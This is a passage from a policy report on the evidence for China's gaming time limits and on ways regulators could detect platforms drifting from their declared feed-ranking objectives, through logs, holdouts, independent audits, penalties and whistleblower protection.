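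The companies did not give independent researchers their data on minors. For *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (2023), Zendle, Flick and colleagues instead used anonymous records from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games. The records covered about 7 billion hours of play by 2.4 billion player profiles in China in the 11 weeks before and the 11 weeks after the 2019 rules. The researchers counted a week's play as heavy if someone played for more than four hours on six days. At a reviewer's suggestion, they later made the same comparison for the 2021 rules.

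| Rules | Heavy play before | Heavy play after | Average hours a week before | Average hours a week after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.77% | 0.88% | 1.64 | 1.76 |
| September 2021 | 0.44% | 0.59% | 1.29 | 1.51 |

Heavy play rose slightly both times, but Zendle and colleagues don't conclude that the rules backfired. The odds of heavy play rose by 14% in 2019, well below the twofold change they had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. Heavy play rose more over the same weeks in Belgium, Poland, Russia and several other countries that had no such rule. The researchers also found no fall in heavy play among 10,000 players who had been active in every week of the study, including any who later appeared to be playing from abroad.

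The most serious objection is that the records don't include players' ages. Tencent, China's largest game company, reported that minors accounted for only 6.4% of playing time on its games in September 2020. If minors had the same share of heavy play in Unity's records, and the 2019 rules had stopped all heavy play by minors, the overall figure would have fallen only from 0.77% to 0.72%. The odds of heavy play often changed by far more than that from one week to another. The rules could have halved the total only if minors accounted for about half of all heavy play.

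Tencent's figure dates from after the 2019 rules took effect, and minors may have had a larger share before then or on other companies' games. Even so, the data could have looked much the same if the law had worked perfectly on minors. Zendle and colleagues acknowledge that adults could have played more while minors played less, but still consider an ineffective policy the most plausible explanation. Their study is good evidence that heavy play did not fall greatly overall, but weak evidence about the children the rules covered.

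Unity's records also come mainly from small developers. Tencent says it enforces the limits, but officials would struggle to check tens of thousands of small companies, and young players may have moved to games that didn't enforce them. In that case the rules could have worked at Tencent without reducing children's total playing time. Meta's 2026 settlement ties its stricter time limit to similar duties for rivals because of the same risk. Minors can also borrow an adult's account, a known loophole in the Chinese rules. The researchers found no rise in new accounts after the 2019 rules, but that doesn't rule out children using a parent's existing account.

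From 2011 to 2021, South Korea similarly barred online game companies from serving under-16s between midnight and early morning, and then repealed the ban. An analysis cited by Zendle and colleagues suggests that the ban did not reduce playing time, but the analysis relied on players' own reports, which are often inaccurate. The ban therefore stayed in law for ten years without good evidence that it worked.

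A limit in minutes is far more precise than an order to make a feed "less engagement-oriented", but a regulator still has to know whose minutes to count and where else those people are playing. Zendle and colleagues call for systems that would give independent researchers access to playing-time data, linked to details such as age, while protecting players' privacy. China could have required companies to report playing time by age group, starting several months before the 2019 rules. Researchers would then have had a baseline for minors specifically, and could have checked whether any fall in their playing time at Tencent was matched by a rise elsewhere.

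## Monitoring and enforcement designs matched to known failures

A regulator that wants to detect drift five years from now has to decide today what platforms must record and who will check the records. Otherwise it will have no baseline, just as researchers had none for minors under China's gaming limits.

In *Better Feeds*, Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), members of a working group of academics and industry experts convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, set out a detailed plan. Platforms would publish what goes into their ranking and how they judge their ranking teams, measure the effects of changes for at least a year, and offer at least one feed designed for "long-term user value". Such a feed matches what people want on reflection, as stated preferences or surveys reveal it. Minors would get one by default. A platform that didn't know what served minors in the long term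 would have to give them a non-personalised feed instead.

The plan concentrates on disclosure, defaults and measurement. Proposals on auditors' pay, penalties and competition come mostly from elsewhere.

### A log of what the system learned to predict

If engineers retrained a "worth my time" model on watch time, it would pass most current checks because its name and ranking weight would stay the same. An inspector could find the change if the platform had to keep a dated record of each model's training labels, meaning the outcomes it learned to predict. The record would also include the ranking weights, the teams' goals and every launch decision, with test results for the versions the platform rejected. If the platform deposited a digital fingerprint of each entry with the regulator, it could not secretly rewrite the entry later.

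Moehring and colleagues want platforms to disclose some of this publicly. A platform with a weighted formula would disclose which quartile each weight falls in rather than its exact value, partly because companies may claim that exact weights are trade secrets. A platform that ranks by the output of one large model would disclose how it constructed the training labels or the reward that the model learns to maximise.

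Published weights can mislead because they depend on the units of each signal. A platform that switches from measuring predicted watch time in minutes to seconds can cut the weight to a sixtieth of its old value without changing the ranking. Moehring and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its signal. In an invented example, a weight of 0.6 per minute and a standard deviation of 2 minutes give 1.2, as do a weight of 0.01 per second and a standard deviation of 120 seconds.

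Quartiles are too coarse to reveal small changes in weights, though. In the earlier example of the provocative opinion and the tax explainer, with a survey weight of 0.5, raising the comment weight from 5 to 6 puts the opinion first. On a platform with a hundred signals, comments would probably be in the top quartile before and after the change. Inspectors need the exact weights even if the public gets only quartiles.

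An auditor can also use the log to decide when to test again. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which concerns language models supplied to organisations by outside providers, argues that audit evidence expires whenever the provider changes the model, so changes should trigger new tests. A feed changes too often to test after every change, but a regulator could require a new test whenever a platform changes a model's labels or moves a major weight by more than a set amount. Mozilla Foundation's *Layered oversight and scrutiny* proposes a public change log as well, so that outsiders can see how a company has revised its statements about its ranking.

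Engineers already need many of these records, so keeping them should cost little. The greater burden on the company is legal, since any entry could become evidence in court. Managers would therefore have a reason to make decisions in meetings and write bland entries afterwards. Inspectors could respond by interviewing staff and by checking whether a model retrained on the logged data matches the live one. The evidence for a log is indirect. Outsiders misread the 2020 chronological-feed experiment partly because they had no dated list of Facebook's emergency changes.

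### Holdouts that last a year

A log records what engineers changed but not how the changes affected users. Moehring and colleagues would require every platform to set aside a new group of users each year, called a holdout, and keep them on the old design for at least 12 months. These users would receive only changes that prevent immediate harm without raising engagement or revenue. The platform would publish how the holdout differed from ordinary users in retention, survey answers and measures of harm or benefit, and an independent auditor would check the work.

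Suppose a platform has promised to rank videos by "worth my time" answers. Its engineers then mix a little more watch time into the ranking model's training data 30 times during the year. Each change lowers the share of users who call their time on the app worthwhile by 0.1 percentage points. Meanwhile, creators make better videos, which would have raised that share by 3 points if the ranking had stayed the same.

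| Share calling their time worthwhile | Start | Month 4 | Month 8 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Holdout | 60% | 61% | 62% | 63% |
| Difference, in points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

An auditor who visits at the start and again after 12 months finds the same formula, the same weights and the same 60%, and gives a positive opinion both times. The company's own launch tests also miss the change. A test needs about 3.8 million survey answers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 0.1 points, compared with about 4,200 for the full 3 points.

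If one user in twenty answers the survey, a holdout of 84,000 people is large enough. That is less than 0.1% of users on a platform with a hundred million. Minors and the heaviest users would need larger samples of their own, as Moehring and colleagues recommend.

A holdout measures change from its starting point, so it can protect a restraint only once the platform has adopted one. A company that ranked purely by engagement throughout would have no difference to report. Renewing the holdout each year also hides the total drift. Over five years, the drift in the example would appear as five differences of 3 points, each measured from a worse feed than the one before, and the regulator would have to add them up.

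Moehring and colleagues warn that a company could neglect the holdout's models, which would make the new version look better by comparison. They want auditors to check that engineers keep retraining those models. But the drift in the example also happens through retraining. If engineers mix the extra watch time into both groups' models, the difference between the groups disappears. The auditor therefore needs to check in the log that the holdout's models get fresh data but keep their original mix of labels.

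Even an honestly run holdout can understate the harm, because creators adapt their posts to the feed most people see, and those posts also reach people in the holdout. People in the holdout also miss a year of improvements.

Long holdouts are practical. Meta has withheld adverts from one group of users for years, and Twitter did the same with its personalised feed. Luo and colleagues also recommend long-term, system-level measurement after studying the sleep reminders. No one has tested whether compulsory publication would change what a company launches.

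### Evidence the platform cannot edit

The company runs the holdout and writes the log, so a regulator also needs evidence from outside the company. The equivalent of a road test for cars would be a panel of ordinary users who share their feeds, along with test accounts that researchers run for months without announcing them. Regulators in the UK and Australia already survey people regularly about their experiences online, which requires no data from platforms. If a company reported rising satisfaction while an independent survey found the opposite, inspectors would have a specific discrepancy to investigate.

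Audits can fail when the company knows their dates in advance. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulate a company that reports a figure in 12 successive periods, some of which an auditor verifies. A company that knows which periods will be verified can report honestly in those and misstate the figure by 5 percentage points in all the others. The auditor then never finds a discrepancy, so a policy of checking more often after finding one doesn't help.

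This evasion stops working when the auditor chooses the dates at random and keeps them private. If the auditor checks four of the 12 periods and recognises every false figure, a company that misreports in three periods has a 25% chance of escaping detection, and one that misreports in eight has a 0.2% chance.

A company can also weaken the check by supplying less data. When it reports a share of 40%, sampling error could explain a discrepancy of about 3 percentage points in a sample of 1,000, but almost 10 in a sample of 100. A false figure that is 5 points out would therefore pass in the smaller sample. Burnat and Davidson propose flagging any report that uses fewer than 500 cases. They tested these policies on simulated data, so the results don't show how often real platforms behave this way.

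Volunteers who share their feeds with researchers expose posts by friends who never agreed to take part, and volunteers differ from other users. The platform could also sue researchers who collect data themselves or run test accounts. The Mozilla Foundation proposes a legal safe harbour for public-interest research, including work by journalists and campaign groups. For sensitive data, it suggests "clean rooms", secure research environments from which nothing leaves without a privacy review. A platform could still try to identify test accounts and treat them better, but comparing their feeds with volunteers' feeds would help to reveal this.

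### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Very large platforms in the EU choose and pay their own auditors, and so did factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the environmental regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Under the existing system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution readings as below the legal limit, even though the state already barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

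The researchers changed the system for a random half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a fifth of the readings without warning, and in the second year the more accurate auditors earned more. Auditors at these plants were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the selection of better auditors does not explain the result. The plants also cut their pollution, and most of the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

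Each audit cost 45,000 rupees. Under the old system an audit cost about 24,000, which was too little to pay for proper measurements. Duflo and colleagues made the changes together, so they can't say which one mattered most.

A regulator could copy this by charging platforms a levy, assigning the auditors and sending a second team to repeat some of their tests. An engineer in Gujarat could compare a reading with a legal limit, but repeating a test of a feed won't mean much until there is an agreed measure.

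Platforms also have few specialist auditors to choose from, and an auditor may hope for other work from the platform it audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns AI developers, recommends a waiting period before staff move between an auditor and a company it audits, limits on other services that the auditor sells, and a public register of conflicts of interest.

### What ranking staff earn bonuses for

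The testimony about Instagram's break prompt suggests that usage metrics can hold back a safety feature. A legislator could address this by barring companies from tying ranking staff's bonuses or promotions to time spent and return visits, or by requiring survey results to count for at least as much.

Moehring and colleagues ask only that companies publish the metrics they use to evaluate ranking teams. A platform may track thousands of metrics, but the few that affect pay and promotion reveal its priorities. They would be alarmed if a team were consistently judged on engagement alone. Regulators could allow exceptions where publishing a goal would reveal an unreleased product.

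A company could easily publish one set of goals and use another, as Moehring and colleagues acknowledge, so an auditor would have to check which goals it uses. One test would be to compare engineers' promotions with the effects of the changes they launched. Informal rewards are harder to police. Employees who receive company shares profit from higher engagement even without a target, although each engineer has only a tiny influence on the share price. Senior executives have more influence and usually more shares.

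Support for such limits comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model and from testimony about one company. But return visits can mean that a product has improved, so a team without that figure might take longer to notice its mistakes.

### Faster penalties and personal liability

EU cases on ranking have lasted more than two years while the platforms kept their revenue. A daily penalty that ran from the first day of the breach would remove the gain from delay. The EU's periodic penalties do not. A regulator could also use an interim order to make the platform return to its last compliant version while the case continued. A properly maintained holdout would already be running that version, which would answer any objection from the company that it no longer worked.

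The threat of an order or a mounting fine worked quickly against TikTok Lite and Meta in Taiwan, but in both cases officials could see or count the breach. A platform accused of drift would dispute the measurement. If a regulator ran 12 independent monthly tests, each with a 5% rate of false alarms, a compliant company would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Burnat and Davidson tested a stricter threshold that corrects for repeated testing, but it can take longer to detect a false report. Under a sensible rule, the regulator would investigate after one failed test and backdate the penalty only after confirming the breach.

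Fines fall on the company, while the managers who chose to depart from the system's declared objective may already have collected their bonuses. In November 2025, members of the European Parliament suggested that senior managers could be personally liable for serious and persistent breaches, particularly of rules on protecting minors and checking age (European Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*). For ranking systems, a named executive could certify each year that the log was complete and that the system pursued that objective. The law would have to specify the executive's rank, or companies would give the job to someone junior. Liability could also make executives block useful changes, and nobody has shown that it would make ranking rules last.

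### Protection for employees who report drift

Inspectors can miss a false log or a second set of goals even when dozens of employees know about it. Much of what the public knows about Facebook's ranking comes from documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021. Moehring and colleagues note that the findings of Meta's surveys of minors, which asked about experiences such as hate speech and unwanted sexual advances, became public only through litigation by state attorneys general.

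A whistleblower protection law would stop companies from dismissing or suing employees who take evidence to a regulator, and would override confidentiality agreements that forbid it. Such a law costs the state little, but companies could respond by restricting access to documents, sending sensitive questions through lawyers, or ending the research so that there are no bad results to leak. Whistleblower protection therefore works best alongside compulsory holdouts and surveys.

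Leaks have been valuable as evidence, but it is less clear how many more people would come forward with better legal protection. Regulators would also have to consider that leakers may hold grudges or quote selectively.

### The same rule for every rival

Auditors cannot remove a company's incentive to drift from its rules when it fears losing users to a less restrained competitor. Two European proposals from autumn 2026 would cover many more companies than the duties on very large platforms. The KIDS Act contains design rules for social networks, video-sharing platforms, online games, app stores and AI chatbots, which would apply directly and uniformly in every member state (Dreyer, *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*). Large platforms would have to file audited compliance plans within 30 days (Rijo, 2026, *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*).

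Rijo says the ranking duty would require platforms to drop implicit engagement signals for minors. That is much stricter than the version officials described, which would ban relying "solely" on engagement and which a platform could satisfy by giving survey responses a token weight. How long the rule lasts may depend on which version survives negotiations with the Parliament and the member states.

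The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November. Its ban on deceptive and manipulative design would apply to every trader with an online interface, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for widespread breaches (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026)). This proposal and the proposed KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions (Fernandes and Palumbo, *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026)). This could partly answer the complaint that the Digital Services Act never specified what it prohibits. Before the KIDS Act appeared, a Commission official said that a list of dos and don'ts could speed up enforcement (Brandstätter, *Online platforms could face child-safety dos and don'ts list, EU official says* (2026)).

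The Commission estimates that the Digital Fairness Act could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including the value of lost time. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) cites this figure in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* but objects that the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome many of the proposal's ideas but question its scope and coherence.

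Wider coverage also spreads inspectors more thinly. An agency that can make 50 inspections a year could visit 25 platforms twice each, but would reach only 1% of 5,000 companies. The large platforms would then be right to suspect that their smaller rivals were ignoring the rules. A regulator could instead inspect the services where people spend the most total time, and add any app that grew quickly.

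### Third-party feeds and limits on advertising

All these mechanisms leave the same company in charge of the feed and the advertising. People vs Big Tech's *Safe by Default* proposes that very large platforms open their systems to independent services, which would select and order posts for users who opted in. A non-profit or a newspaper could then offer Instagram users a feed without having to persuade them to leave the platform.

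The browser extensions in the field experiments showed that outsiders can reorder a platform's posts. A lasting service would need money to run its models and permission to see posts from private accounts, which raises privacy problems. If it sold advertising, it would have the same reason as the platform to rank by engagement. The platform could also supply posts late or charge high prices for access. X raised its prices for data access, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers had used to follow public posts. Unless the law changed the default, most people would probably stay on the platform's own feed.

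A tax on advertising is less targeted. In the earlier game between two platforms, a company whose rival chose restraint earned 12 from engagement ranking and 10 from restraint. A flat 20% tax would reduce these to 9.6 and 8, so engagement ranking would still earn more. The difference would shrink from 2 to 1.6, which would make fines somewhat more effective.

Legislators could instead ban adverts after a user's first hour each day. A platform would then earn nothing directly from the second hour, but it could show more adverts in the first or work harder to bring people back every day. Some services would start charging, which could leave users worse off, as in Ichihashi and Kim's model.

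### Objections to intensive oversight

Regulators have too few staff to read every record of a platform's experiments. A large platform may run 10,000 experiments a year, which would take one inspector 1,000 working days to review at ten a day. If 2% of the records reveal a breach, a random sample of 200 has a 98% chance of including at least one, and one person could read it in a month. This assumes that the platform keeps honest records and that the inspector recognises a breach, so the agency needs a few people who have built recommender systems.

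Privacy law conflicts with keeping a complete log, because a platform can't keep someone's data to retrain an old model for an auditor if that person has the right to have it deleted. The platform could keep the label definitions and summary statistics instead, but then an auditor couldn't reproduce the model exactly. Trade secrets are easier to handle, because inspectors can see the exact weights under a duty of confidentiality while the public sees less.

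In the United States, a company could challenge even a disclosure rule as compelled speech. Moehring and colleagues therefore wrote their main proposals with American law in mind and suggested further measures for other countries, such as making a feed designed for long-term value the default for adults. The Knight-Georgetown Institute acknowledges that American courts might not uphold even laws based on the main proposals.

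A legislator could also write a poor metric into law. Burnat and Davidson warned that platforms will optimise for any published safety score, and platforms could do the same with answers to a survey question. Moehring and colleagues leave the choice of metrics for long-term value to each platform, which avoids fixing one in law but lets the company pick a measure that makes it look good. A regulator could keep a few survey questions unchanged for comparison over time and replace others each year. The Digital Fairness Act proposal has similar flexibility, since the Commission could add to the list of banned designs without a new law.

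The hardest disagreement is over what should replace engagement. In Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Jonathan Stray, who led the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, says that ranking by engagement helps retain users and is not always bad for them. People who return to a product for years probably get something from it. Edelson acknowledges that researchers don't yet know exactly how to make social media safer.

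Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025), in *Recommending With, Not For*, object to leaving the choice of a system's goals to designers. They want users, creators and other affected people to help set them and decide how to evaluate the system. This would be slow, and the participants might disagree as much as the experts do. Governments could also abuse a power to choose the goals, and China already tells platforms to spread "positive energy".

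A regulator can check whether a platform has drifted from its declared objective without deciding which objective is best. If a platform declares that it ranks by survey answers, inspectors can test whether it still does so three years later. Someone still has to decide which declarations are acceptable, because a company could otherwise declare an objective so vague that no change would count as drift.

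| Failure | Mechanism | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A signal changes meaning but keeps its name | Log of labels, weights and launches | Weak to moderate: missing records have misled outsiders |
| Small changes add up unnoticed | Year-long holdouts with published results | Moderate for detection, weak for changing conduct |
| The platform behaves better under test | User panels, surveys and unannounced accounts | Strong for cars, moderate for feeds |
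| Auditors depend on the companies they check | Independent assignment and pay, with repeat tests | Strong for factories in one randomised trial, untested for ranking |
| Staff gain from raising engagement | Limits on targets and bonuses | Weak: theory and testimony |
| Delay is profitable | Backdated daily penalties, interim orders, executive liability | Moderate for visible breaches, weak for ranking |
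| Managers hide goals or findings | Whistleblower protection | Moderate for the value of leaks, weak for the effect of legal protection |
| Restraint loses users to rivals | One rule for all competitors | Moderate: theory, and experiments in which users moved to other apps |
| Advertising rewards extra attention | Third-party feeds, advertising taxes or limits | Weak: mostly theory |
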